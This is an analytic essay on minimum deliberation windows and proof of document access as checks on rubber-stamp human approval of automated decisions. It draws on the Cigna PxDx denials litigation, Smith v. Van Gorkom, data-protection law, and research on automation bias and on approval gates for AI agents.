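# Minimum deliberation windows and proof of information access as checks on rubber-stamp approval

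## Rubber-stamp approval and what the law asks of a human reviewer

Rubber-stamp approval means approving a decision without any examination that could have changed the outcome. Boards and ministries can do this too, but the term has become more important with automated decision-making, in which software produces a result (refuse this claim, grant this loan) and a person, the reviewer, has to approve it before it takes effect. The case file is all the documents and data, including attachments, that the reviewer ought to consider. An outside observer can't distinguish an approval given after an hour's reading from one given after a single click.

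Two controls aim to distinguish genuine review from rubber-stamp approval. One imposes a waiting period between delivery of the case file and approval. The other keeps a cryptographic record of which documents the reviewer opened. The failures they address are easiest to see in two cases, one from American health insurance and one from company law.

### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, drawing on internal Cigna records and interviews with former officials. The system is called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For certain tests and procedures, Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it would pay, and software compares each incoming bill with the list. Many states require an insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the company refuses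 it on medical grounds, so claims whose codes did not match went to Cigna's medical directors. The directors signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

At that average pace, reviewing all 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 40 hours' work at the same pace. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster routine of 50 claims in about 10 seconds. One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician himself. Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency.

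The list was designed for speed. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built it, told ProPublica that reviewing a claim for a cheap test cost the company more than paying the bill, and former executives estimated that processing a denial cost a few hundred dollars. In a 2014 presentation, Cigna expected that adding one nerve test to the list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Had a doctor reviewed each of those claims at a few hundred dollars apiece, the denials would have lost money. Any control that makes the doctor look at the claim restores that cost. Muney objected to manual review for this reason, because Cigna would have to hire many more medical directors.

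Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In a public reply, Cigna (2023) called PxDx (its own spelling) a simple process that runs on software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and pointed out that it applies only after the patient has been treated. In a fuller statement, Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims it handles are paid automatically, and that the denials amount to less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A physician whose codes do not match can resubmit the claim with a corrected code.

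Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's account. The 94% figure describes approvals, which need no doctor's signature, while the complaint concerns denials. Cigna says its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", but it doesn't say how long they take or whether they open the file. Cigna could make a serious argument that a code mismatch is a clerical matter to which a doctor has little to add. The van Terheyden case is evidence against that. A company doctor upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside physician who went through the medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

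### The lawsuit

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in July 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Under their health plans, a medical director must decide what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that, by the patients' own account, doctors used the algorithm, so a medical director had decided. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this reading in the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan, even under the standard of review most deferential to the insurer. A California statute also allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny requests on grounds of medical necessity. The judge wrote that doctors who spend an average of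 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The 1.2-second figure is an allegation that nobody has yet proved in court. At this stage of a case, an American judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

The judge did look at evidence on one question, whether Cigna had used PxDx on each plaintiff's insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces its own letter to the patient, and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung. The plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut this. Drozd therefore found that Cigna had not used PxDx on those three people's insurance claims, so they could not sue over it. He also dismissed all the legal claims for the unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan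 terms that entitled them to the money.

The case has since slowed, and the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed in August, left two named plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), from the same month, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing depositions with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The scheduling order sets trial for 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

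### A merger in two hours

People approve things unread even without software. In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chairman and chief executive of the railway car leasing company Trans Union, took an offer for the whole firm to his board. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) recounts what happened. Van Gorkom called the special meeting a day ahead, told almost nobody its purpose, and did not invite the company's investment bank. He spoke for twenty minutes at the meeting but did not mention that he had proposed the price of $55 a share himself, or how he had reached it. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study them before or during the meeting. The finance department had a recent study that put the range for a leveraged buy-out at $55 to $65 a share, but Van Gorkom had not looked at it or asked for the board to have it.

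The directors approved the sale after two hours. Shareholders sued, and the trial judge ruled for the directors because he thought they had informed themselves well enough. The Supreme Court reversed his decision. American courts normally leave a board's decisions alone under the business judgment rule, but the rule protects only directors who have informed themselves first. According to the law-review comment *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, the court held these directors personally liable for gross negligence.

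Four of the five outside directors ran companies of their own, and the court accepted that the whole board knew Trans Union's business and finances well. But that general knowledge did not make up for their ignorance of this particular deal. The court set no minimum length for a board meeting. It treated the two-hour meeting and the directors' failure to study the agreement as evidence that they were uninformed, though an experienced trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

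The precedent is also weaker than its fame suggests. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a teaching edition, describes it as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay damages for breaching the duty of care. In response, the state legislature let companies exempt directors from such damages in their charters, which most now do. The editor doubts that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today.

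In both cases, the reviewers' haste and unread papers came to light only afterwards, through leaked records or litigation. The two controls make time and access to the documents conditions of approval. A *minimum deliberation window* is the shortest time that must pass between delivery of the case file and a valid approval. *Proof of information access* is a record meant to show that the reviewer opened specified versions of specified documents before approving. It relies on a hash function, which computes a short string, called a digest, that changes if the file changes. An *approval gate* is the software step that blocks a decision until the required approval and conditions are on record. It can enforce either control or both, so that a signature given too early, or with the attachments unopened, would have no effect.

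### What counts as a rubber stamp

Under the definition at the start of this section, an approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer did nothing that could have revealed an error, had there been one. It is still a rubber stamp if the recommendation happened to be right. Most of the PXDX denials may well have been correct under Cigna's coverage policies, but the doctors who signed them had no way of knowing whether they were.

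The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A low rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping on its own, because reviewers may honestly agree with a good system. If software is right 99 times in 100, a diligent reviewer will approve about 99 of every 100 recommendations, and a reviewer who never reads them will approve about as many. A low rate becomes stronger evidence only when we also know something about how often the system errs.

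A reviewer can also examine a case properly and still get it wrong, as the Cigna doctor who handled van Terheyden's appeal seems to have done. The letter upholding the refusal cited van Terheyden's records, which showed no earlier diagnosis of vitamin D deficiency, so somebody had apparently consulted them. The reasoning was poor, because a patient can hardly document a deficiency without a test, but waiting longer or opening more files would not obviously have improved it.

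Some reviewers have no power to refuse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes several such cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on flawed assumptions about human oversight. One involves the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to set school grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm worked in practice, and more information or time would not have given it that power. The fault in such a case lies with whoever designed the post, and it is wrong to accuse a reviewer who could not refuse of rubber-stamping. Fear can have much the same effect, and the EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because of what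 will happen to them if it turns out to have been right.

The EDPS defines oversight as "meaningful" when it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or a symbolic gesture. Because this definition depends on results, a conscientious reviewer would fail it if the system made no mistakes. It is safer to judge a single approval by which mistakes the reviewer was in a position to catch.

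### Automation bias

Reviewers who examine a case may still accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can affect even diligent reviewers with no quota to meet. The EDPS describes an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions for grading each image on the standard breast imaging scale. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and this included experienced radiologists.

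These specialists were doing the central task of their profession with the image in front of them, and a log would have recorded that they opened every file. An experiment with a few dozen readers cannot establish how often this happens in an ordinary clinic, where the AI may err less often and the radiologist has other information. The direction of the effect still poses a problem for engagement checks, which infer review from traces of activity such as time spent or files opened, because the bias affects what people do with the evidence after they open it.

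Evidence from the field is harder to interpret. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may be, but officers would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right, and the EDPS gives no figures on how they did when it was wrong. The mammogram experiment is better evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were false.

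The EDPS concludes that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, regardless of who signs off. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. A company could have a clerk approve each automated decision and then claim that the article no longer applied because the decision was not "solely" automated. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the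 article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender who receives the score draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a lender's employee approves or refuses the loan afterwards.

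Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act permits fully automated decisions in more cases than EU law does, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It does not specify what a reviewer must do for their involvement to be meaningful, but it lets ministers declare by regulation that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

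California is more concrete. The state's privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the technology's output, must review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to change the decision. A doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds with the files closed would fail on the reviewing and analysing alone. (The Cigna plaintiffs rely on older law: the statute on medical necessity and the terms of their plans.)

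Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override or disregard its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new dates for the Act's high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

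The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in 2026 as a follow-up to the paper on flawed assumptions, gives more practical detail. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves and states that it is not a formal compliance tool, so it is not binding. On time for review, it calls for "realistic timeframes", which means a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties while a person is overseeing decisions, and "cool-down" periods for people who handle high-stakes or distressing cases. These periods give the reviewer rest but do not delay any decision, so they are not deliberation windows. The checklist also calls for more than one person to independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. It further calls for decision logs, a note of every override, and regular audits of a sample of the logs, and gives 10% as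 an example of the sample size.

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a review or requires an organisation to prove that the reviewer opened the file. A few provisions come close. The EDPS's workload quota limits how many cases a person handles in a shift, which implies an average time per case, but a reviewer could still approve the first hundred without scrutiny and study the last two. For systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, the AI Act requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, and that the system's log identify them. The log does not have to show what they looked at. The regulators' phrase about all the relevant data and California's "review and analyse" both presuppose that somebody opened the documents, but the organisation decides how it would show this if challenged.

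It is fair to argue that the law should not set a minimum review time, because decisions differ too much for one figure to suit them all and a judge needs no threshold to see that 1.2 seconds is too little. Dave Jones, California's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review of a few seconds meeting the state's requirement for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Longer reviews are harder to judge. Forty seconds might be ample for a mismatched code but absurdly short for a contested disability claim, and under an open standard neither the reviewer nor the patient can know beforehand whether a given approval will comply. The Cigna plaintiffs are in their fourth year of litigation and still do not know whether the reviews in their case did. British ministers could use their power over "meaningful human involvement" to set a figure for particular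 kinds of decision. Unless they do, an organisation that wants a minimum has to choose its own.

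## How a minimum deliberation window works

An organisation that chooses its own minimum needs a rule that software can apply. Let *d* be the time at which the reviewer receives the case file, *t* the time of approval, and *W* the length of the window. The approval is valid only if *t* − *d* ≥ *W*. If the file arrives at 10:00 on Monday and *W* is 24 hours, the approval gate accepts a signature only from 10:00 on Tuesday. The rule is only as reliable as the record of those two times, which depends on who controls the clock.

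The gate has to reject any signature submitted before the window ends. If it stored the early signature and released the decision later, a reviewer could still sign one second after delivery, and the window would delay the result by a day without adding any time spent thinking about it.

A deadline sets the latest time for an answer, whereas a minimum window sets the earliest. A gate can apply both, so that approval must come after *W* but before some later time *D*. For AI agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends that reviewers have enough context to decide within a defined time, with someone to turn to when they are unavailable. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the system approves work automatically if the customer who posted the task doesn't respond within a delay the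 customer has set. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advises keeping this delay short so that workers get paid. That is reasonable for paying people, but the same rule would approve the refusal of an insurance claim without a reviewer.

Windows also differ in length and timing. A timer on the screen might disable the "approve" button for 15 to 60 seconds, which prevents a reflex click but does little else. A window of hours or days gives the reviewer time to read a long file, ask a colleague and come back to it the next morning. The window can also come after a provisional decision, which the gate holds for a set time so that the reviewer can withdraw it before it takes effect. Under American mortgage law, for example, a homeowner who refinances with a new lender can generally cancel until midnight on the third business day after signing, and the lender may not pay out the money until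 then.

### Waiting periods in law

The same body of American law requires a wait before signing. A mortgage lender must make sure the borrower receives the Closing Disclosure, a form listing the loan's final terms and costs, at least three business days before the borrower becomes bound by the loan. A borrower who receives it on Monday can sign on Thursday.

In Germany, a sale of land requires a notary. When a consumer buys from a business, the notary should normally supply the draft contract two weeks before the signing appointment, and must record the reasons in the deed if the consumer had less time. In California, a bill must have been in print and on the internet in its final form for 72 hours before the legislature votes on it. Voters added this rule to the state constitution in 2016 because legislators had been rewriting bills in the last hours of a session and passing them before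 there was time to read them.

California's rule is the closest to an approval gate because a bill passed too early cannot become law. In Germany, a contract is still valid if it is signed before the waiting period ends, but the notary is held responsible for the breach.

These precedents show that a waiting rule can work, but they don't fully apply to automated decisions. Borrowers and house buyers have good reason to use the time because they are about to commit their own money, usually once in several years. A salaried reviewer with a hundred files about strangers has much less reason. Legislators are closer to the reviewer's position, but journalists and opponents can also read a published bill during the 72 hours and warn of problems, whereas nobody outside the organisation normally sees a case file.

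### Choosing the parameters

The simplest rule starts the clock when the complete file reaches the reviewer's queue. Starting it when the file is sent would count delivery time as deliberation time. The mortgage rule therefore presumes that a mailed disclosure arrives three business days after the lender mails it, unless there is evidence that it arrived earlier. Starting the clock when the reviewer first opens the file would prevent reviewers from ignoring the file until the window ends and then signing immediately, but they could delay a case indefinitely by not opening it. If weekends count, a 48-hour window that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before an office worker has had any working time with the file.

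The window may have to restart when new material is added. Otherwise, someone can add a 300-page report a minute before the window closes and still obtain a valid approval. In California, any amendment restarts the 72 hours because the period applies to the final text. The mortgage rule requires a new wait for only three changes: an annual percentage rate that has become inaccurate, a different loan product, or a new penalty for early repayment. For any other change, the lender can supply a corrected form by the time of signing.

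Software can detect a change by comparing digests, but this doesn't show whether the change matters. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), which deals with who may release information about security flaws found by AI systems, ties each human authorisation to a digest of the evidence. A material change to the evidence, the recipients or the policy creates a new revision and cancels the approvals that depended on the old one. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) similarly requires an approval to include the exact version, its hash and the time, and forbids reusing the approval for another document unless an explicit policy allows it. A gate built this way could give every revision its own *d*. However, if every change restarted the window, anyone who wanted to delay approval could keep sending documents. Restarting it only for material changes would require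 a person to judge which changes are material, preferably someone other than the person waiting for the signature. A shorter second window for minor additions would be a workable compromise.

The legal precedents delay only approval. California's legislators can vote a bill down on the day it appears, and a borrower can walk away from a loan at any time. For automated decisions, it makes more sense to delay whichever outcome does the harm. Rejecting a recommendation usually leaves things as they were, but if the system recommends paying a claim, a reviewer who rejects that recommendation harms the claimant as much as one who hastily approves a refusal. One side effect to watch for is that a reviewer with a full queue has a reason to prefer the answer that the gate accepts immediately.

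A rejection also has to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking whether a rejection blocks every way the action could go ahead, and whether a modified action needs a new approval. The author's own approval queue, designed to reserve certain decisions for people, failed this audit.

The length of *W* should depend on the stakes and the size of the file. An organisation might set four working hours for a decision it can easily reverse and two days for the loss of a benefit, then add an hour for every thirty pages. Any such scale gives people a reason to label decisions as low-stakes. Whatever the label, *W* should never be shorter than a competent review takes, or the gate will accept approvals of cases that nobody had time to review properly. *W* must also fit within the deadline *D*. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for human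 oversight of AI in software security, states that the time available before a decision is due must exceed the time a competent review takes. If a case needs an hour's review but an answer within ten minutes, no choice of *W* will work.

The window would be worthless if the person who wants a quick decision could waive it. Under the mortgage rule, only the borrower can waive the window, for a genuine personal financial emergency, and must sign a statement describing the emergency. Lenders may not use a printed form for this, so they can't slip a waiver into the stack of papers. In California, the governor must state in writing that a declared emergency makes the waiver necessary, and two-thirds of the house must then agree in a separate vote. A company could similarly require a written reason and the consent of somebody outside the reviewer's line of management.

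Finally, the gate needs a default if nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in companies, lets the organisation choose between ending the action and holding it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, recommends denial when an approval request times out and requires denial as the default for actions the system has deferred because it lacks context. Denial is a good default when doing nothing is harmless, as it often is when a software agent tries to delete something. But if the recommendation is to pay for someone's treatment, blocking it because nobody signed off is itself an adverse decision without review.

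Another way to handle silence is to ask more people. *xChk* (2026), a system for verifying who approved an agent's action, expands the pool of approvers if the preferred one does not respond in time. A gate with a minimum window would then need a separate clock for each person, because someone who joins on the second day has not yet had the file for *W*. In xChk, the permission from an approval lapses after about 15 minutes, so nobody can save it and use it after the facts have changed.

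### Clock time and attended time

A longer window does not give a reviewer more time per case if the arrival rate and the hours for review stay the same. Suppose a department receives 120 cases a day and has one reviewer with six hours a day for them, or three minutes per case. With a one-day window, about 120 cases are waiting at any moment, since the number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the wait. With a window of ten working days, about 1,200 are waiting, but the reviewer still has three minutes for each because 120 windows expire every day.

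The window lengthens the clock time before approval, whether or not anyone is looking at the file. Attended time, which the reviewer spends on the case, depends on the number of reviewers and the number of cases. If a proper review takes fifteen minutes, the department needs 30 hours of reviewing a day. It can hire four more people or cut the intake to 24 cases a day, but raising *W* would not give reviewers more time for each case.

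A screen timer, by contrast, takes up the reviewer's time if only one case can be open at once. At sixty seconds per case, it would take up two of the six hours. A four-minute timer would limit the reviewer to 90 cases a day and add 30 to the backlog each day, which would at least make the shortage of staff visible. If the reviewer can open fifty cases in fifty tabs, all the timers run at once and the effect disappears. At Cigna, a one-day window would have delayed the 300,000 denials by a day and left the doctors' total effort at about 100 hours. A one-minute timer on each claim would have raised it to 5,000 hours. Cigna would have had to pay for those hours even if the doctors didn't use them to review the claims.

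In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) generalise this arithmetic to software teams in which AI agents write code and a person must approve each change. They compare *G*, the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, with *H*, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their right to make it. They have capacity if they can understand what the decision does and how it might go wrong well enough, in the time available, to answer for it. The same person can have both authority and capacity as long as *G* does not exceed *H*.

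As *G* rises, the reviewer has less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once *G* exceeds some multiple τ of *H*, that time falls below the minimum needed for understanding. The reviewer still signs, but relies on substitutes such as a green tick from the automated tests. They call this ritual review. When a decision goes ahead without anyone having both authority and capacity, they call the result a responsibility vacuum, even though nobody has broken a rule or made a mistake. In the department with 120 cases, where a proper review takes fifteen minutes, *H* is 24 a day and *G* is five times as large.

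In a continuous queue, a deliberation window changes neither number, because every case gets the same extension and all the cases compete for the same reviewer. A window can add to a person's capacity when the problem is one large file due tonight. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated tests makes matters worse, because reviewers then have more green ticks to rely on and no more time to look at the code. Reviewers could come to rely on a "waiting period complete" label in the same way.

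*The Responsibility Vacuum* contains no data, and its examples are schematic. The existence of a limit hardly needs data, since working hours are finite and software can produce decisions faster than any fixed staff can read them. The paper's further claim, that verification collapses completely at the threshold, is doubtful. A reviewer with six hours could examine 24 cases properly and approve the other 96 without examining them, which would be poor practice but would still leave 24 cases that someone had understood.

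*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the review of code changes at one company over time. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed near 50% and automated review took over more of the work. The number of commented reviews per reviewer stayed comparatively flat while silent approvals rose. Reviewers seem to have kept doing roughly the same amount of careful work and let the extra volume through, which fits the figures better than a collapse in careful review. These figures give only a rough idea of how much went unread, since a reviewer may read a good change carefully and have no comment to make.

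Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out: slow the flow of decisions to what people can verify, make somebody responsible for whole batches or for the system, or let the system decide openly and hold the organisation liable. Each has drawbacks, and most organisations avoid choosing. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a version of the slowdown. Their architecture binds AI agents to machine-readable legal instruments, and the organisation caps the rate at which agents may refer decisions to a person. If an agent refers too many, its scope is narrowed or a second approver is required. Narrowing the scope reduces *G*. A second approver adds human work to every case, so this helps only where enough people are available. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture does not cover how well a person evaluates a decision.

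The simplest remedy is to have enough staff. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their work. Ghanem suggests checking this by tracking queue depth and comparing the median review time with the time available. In the department above, a median of two minutes against a one-day window would show that most of the wait was not spent on review.

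A reviewer can wait out the window without reading anything, which is why the window is combined with proof of information access. The combination has no clear inventor, but its parts appear separately in recent work on AI oversight. Ghanem lists adequate time and adequate information among the conditions for effective review, but tests for information by auditing decision records for missing fields. That audit shows what information the reviewer had available, not what the reviewer opened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes among its conditions that the person can obtain the evidence before the decision takes effect. It rates the evidence for human approval gates as only directional, not strong.

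### What the wait is good for, and what it costs

A minimum window helps most when someone is under pressure to make a single decision quickly. Jay Pritzker, the buyer of Trans Union, had told Van Gorkom that he needed an answer by Sunday evening, and the board met on Saturday. If a three-day window had been a fixed condition of any valid approval, the directors would have had time for the papers and advice they went without, and nobody would have needed the courage to ask for a postponement. A junior reviewer whose manager wants a signature before lunch is in a similar position, and can much more easily say "the system won't accept it until tomorrow" than "I'd like to read it first". Pritzker might have withdrawn his offer, though. A fixed wait makes a short ultimatum useless only if the other side knows about the wait and still wants the deal.

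The window also removes one reason to rush, because the organisation can't get its decision sooner by having the reviewer skip the file. Skipping the file still saves the reviewer effort and the employer wages, though. At Cigna the saving was in doctors' time, so a wait would have left the main incentive in place. The window therefore suits boards, senior officials and other reviewers who have few cases and impatient superiors, and helps much less when a reviewer has a queue of thousands.

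A minimum window delays everyone whose case is in the queue. With a one-day window, the 120 people whose cases arrive on a given day wait an extra 120 days in total, mostly in cases where the recommendation was right. A patient may be waiting for a scan, or a tenant for the housing benefit that will stop an eviction. An organisation that holds the applicant's money until it decides can even profit from the delay. One answer is to let favourable decisions take effect at once and delay only refusals, although a large payment to a possible fraudster would call for the reverse, because nobody could recover the money.

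Some decisions cannot wait for a person. Ghanem gives the example of a computer sending stolen data out of the network, where the defence has to act before anyone could read a file. For such cases, an accountable person sets limits in advance on what the machine may do, which Ghanem calls an action envelope, and people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The organisation must be able to undo any action inside the envelope soon enough. Ghanem also expects auditing a sample to catch more errors than approving every action when volumes are high, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

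By the same reasoning, an organisation can split an urgent decision in two. A bank can freeze a suspicious payment immediately, then wait out the window before deciding whether to close the customer's account. A hospital can start a treatment that it can safely stop, and leave the long-term plan for a full review. This works only if the first step is reversible, and a customer whose payment is frozen may lose a house purchase before the window ends.

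For urgent actions that nobody can undo, the remaining option is an emergency waiver, which requires written reasons and a second person's consent. Nearly every manager thinks their own case is urgent, so waivers tend to spread and the organisation should count them. A department that waives the window in 5% of its cases probably has some emergencies, but one that waives it in 60% has either chosen the wrong *W* or stopped applying it.

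## Whether enforced waiting improves judgment

A deliberation window prevents a mistaken approval only if four steps all succeed. The delay must give the reviewer time, the reviewer must spend some of it on the case, the extra attention must reveal the error, and the reviewer must then reject the recommendation. Even when every step works fairly well, the window can miss most errors. Suppose a wait leads half of all reviewers to look at a file again, half of those find the error in it, and four out of five who find it reject the recommendation. The window then stops one in five of the errors that reviewers would otherwise have approved (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2).

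Whether a delay gives reviewers more time to spend on a case depends mainly on staffing, since a longer window adds none when their queue is full. Researchers have tested the other three steps, usually all at once, by making people wait and counting how many wrong recommendations they accept. Most of these studies are several years old, use waits of 5 to 30 seconds, and rely on online workers who are paid a few dollars.

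Counting the errors that people catch is not enough, because a wait might also make them reject good advice. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, write down the accuracy of a person who makes yes-or-no decisions with an AI system's help. In simplified notation, it is

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* is the share of right recommendations the person accepts, and *w* is the share of wrong ones the person accepts. Take a system that is right 90% of the time. A wait that cuts *w* from 80% to 60% adds two percentage points to overall accuracy, but the gain disappears if *r* falls by a little more than two points. The better the system, the less doubt about its correct answers a reviewer can afford.

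### Waiting for the advice

Doctors have long interrupted snap judgements with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on people working with an AI system. The 199 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others either waited 30 seconds for it while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image, had to give their own answer first, or saw it only if they asked.

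When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice from the start followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With the three forcing designs combined, people followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People who worked without any AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

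It is unclear how much of this the 30-second wait achieved by itself. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, but each participant saw only three wrong suggestions per design, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. The forcing designs also did not raise the overall score. Participants chose the best replacement 33% of the time with them and 35% without, a difference well within chance. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they may have done slightly worse when it was right, which is the trade-off in the formula above.

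Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, got a more favourable result by slowing down the algorithm itself. The tasks were simple visual recognition tasks, some done online and some in person. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same line of research, reports that when the algorithm took longer to respond, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". A deliberation window should have this effect, raising *r* while lowering *w*. In interviews after the in-person study, participants often said they had used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

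Those interviews are the most direct evidence that people use a waiting period to think about the case. But the participants had one small task and nothing else to do, whereas a reviewer with a two-day window also has email, meetings and other files.

In both experiments, the wait came before the advice, so participants could form their own view and then check the advice against it. A deliberation window usually starts when the reviewer receives the whole file, including the recommendation. An organisation could get closer to the experiments by releasing the evidence first and the recommendation near the end of the window, though the reviewer would still need some time to consider the recommendation.

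### What people read into a delay

A delay can also change how people rate an AI's answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 online participants a chat assistant that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start answering. Some participants used it to write things, such as a slogan, and others to give advice, such as to a colleague who could not concentrate at home. The length of the wait made no difference to how they worked, as measured by the prompts they sent and edited and the text they copied. But those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20. Many participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

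This is some evidence against the idea that waiting makes people more critical. If the longer waits had made participants scrutinise the answers, they would probably have left some trace in the logs, such as more follow-up questions, but they left none. However, the experiment did not measure whether anyone caught errors, and participants may have read more carefully without doing anything that a log would record. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow".

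Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, had come to the opposite conclusion, that people think less of an algorithm's prediction if it takes a long time. Across nine studies, 1,928 people made 14,184 judgements about predictions of sports results, sales, employees' absences and students' success, according to Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*. The results may differ because people expect a computer to calculate a sales forecast instantly, but think a chat assistant composing a paragraph is doing something harder. Nobody has tested that explanation on both kinds of task together.

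Either effect would be a nuisance in an approval gate, because the reviewer's opinion of the system would shift for reasons unrelated to the case. An easy remedy is to state on the screen that the organisation's own rule causes the wait, so the reviewer has no reason to infer anything about the software from it. The message in the carbohydrate experiment, that the AI was "processing the image", instead attributed the wait to the machine.

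### Waiting with the advice in view

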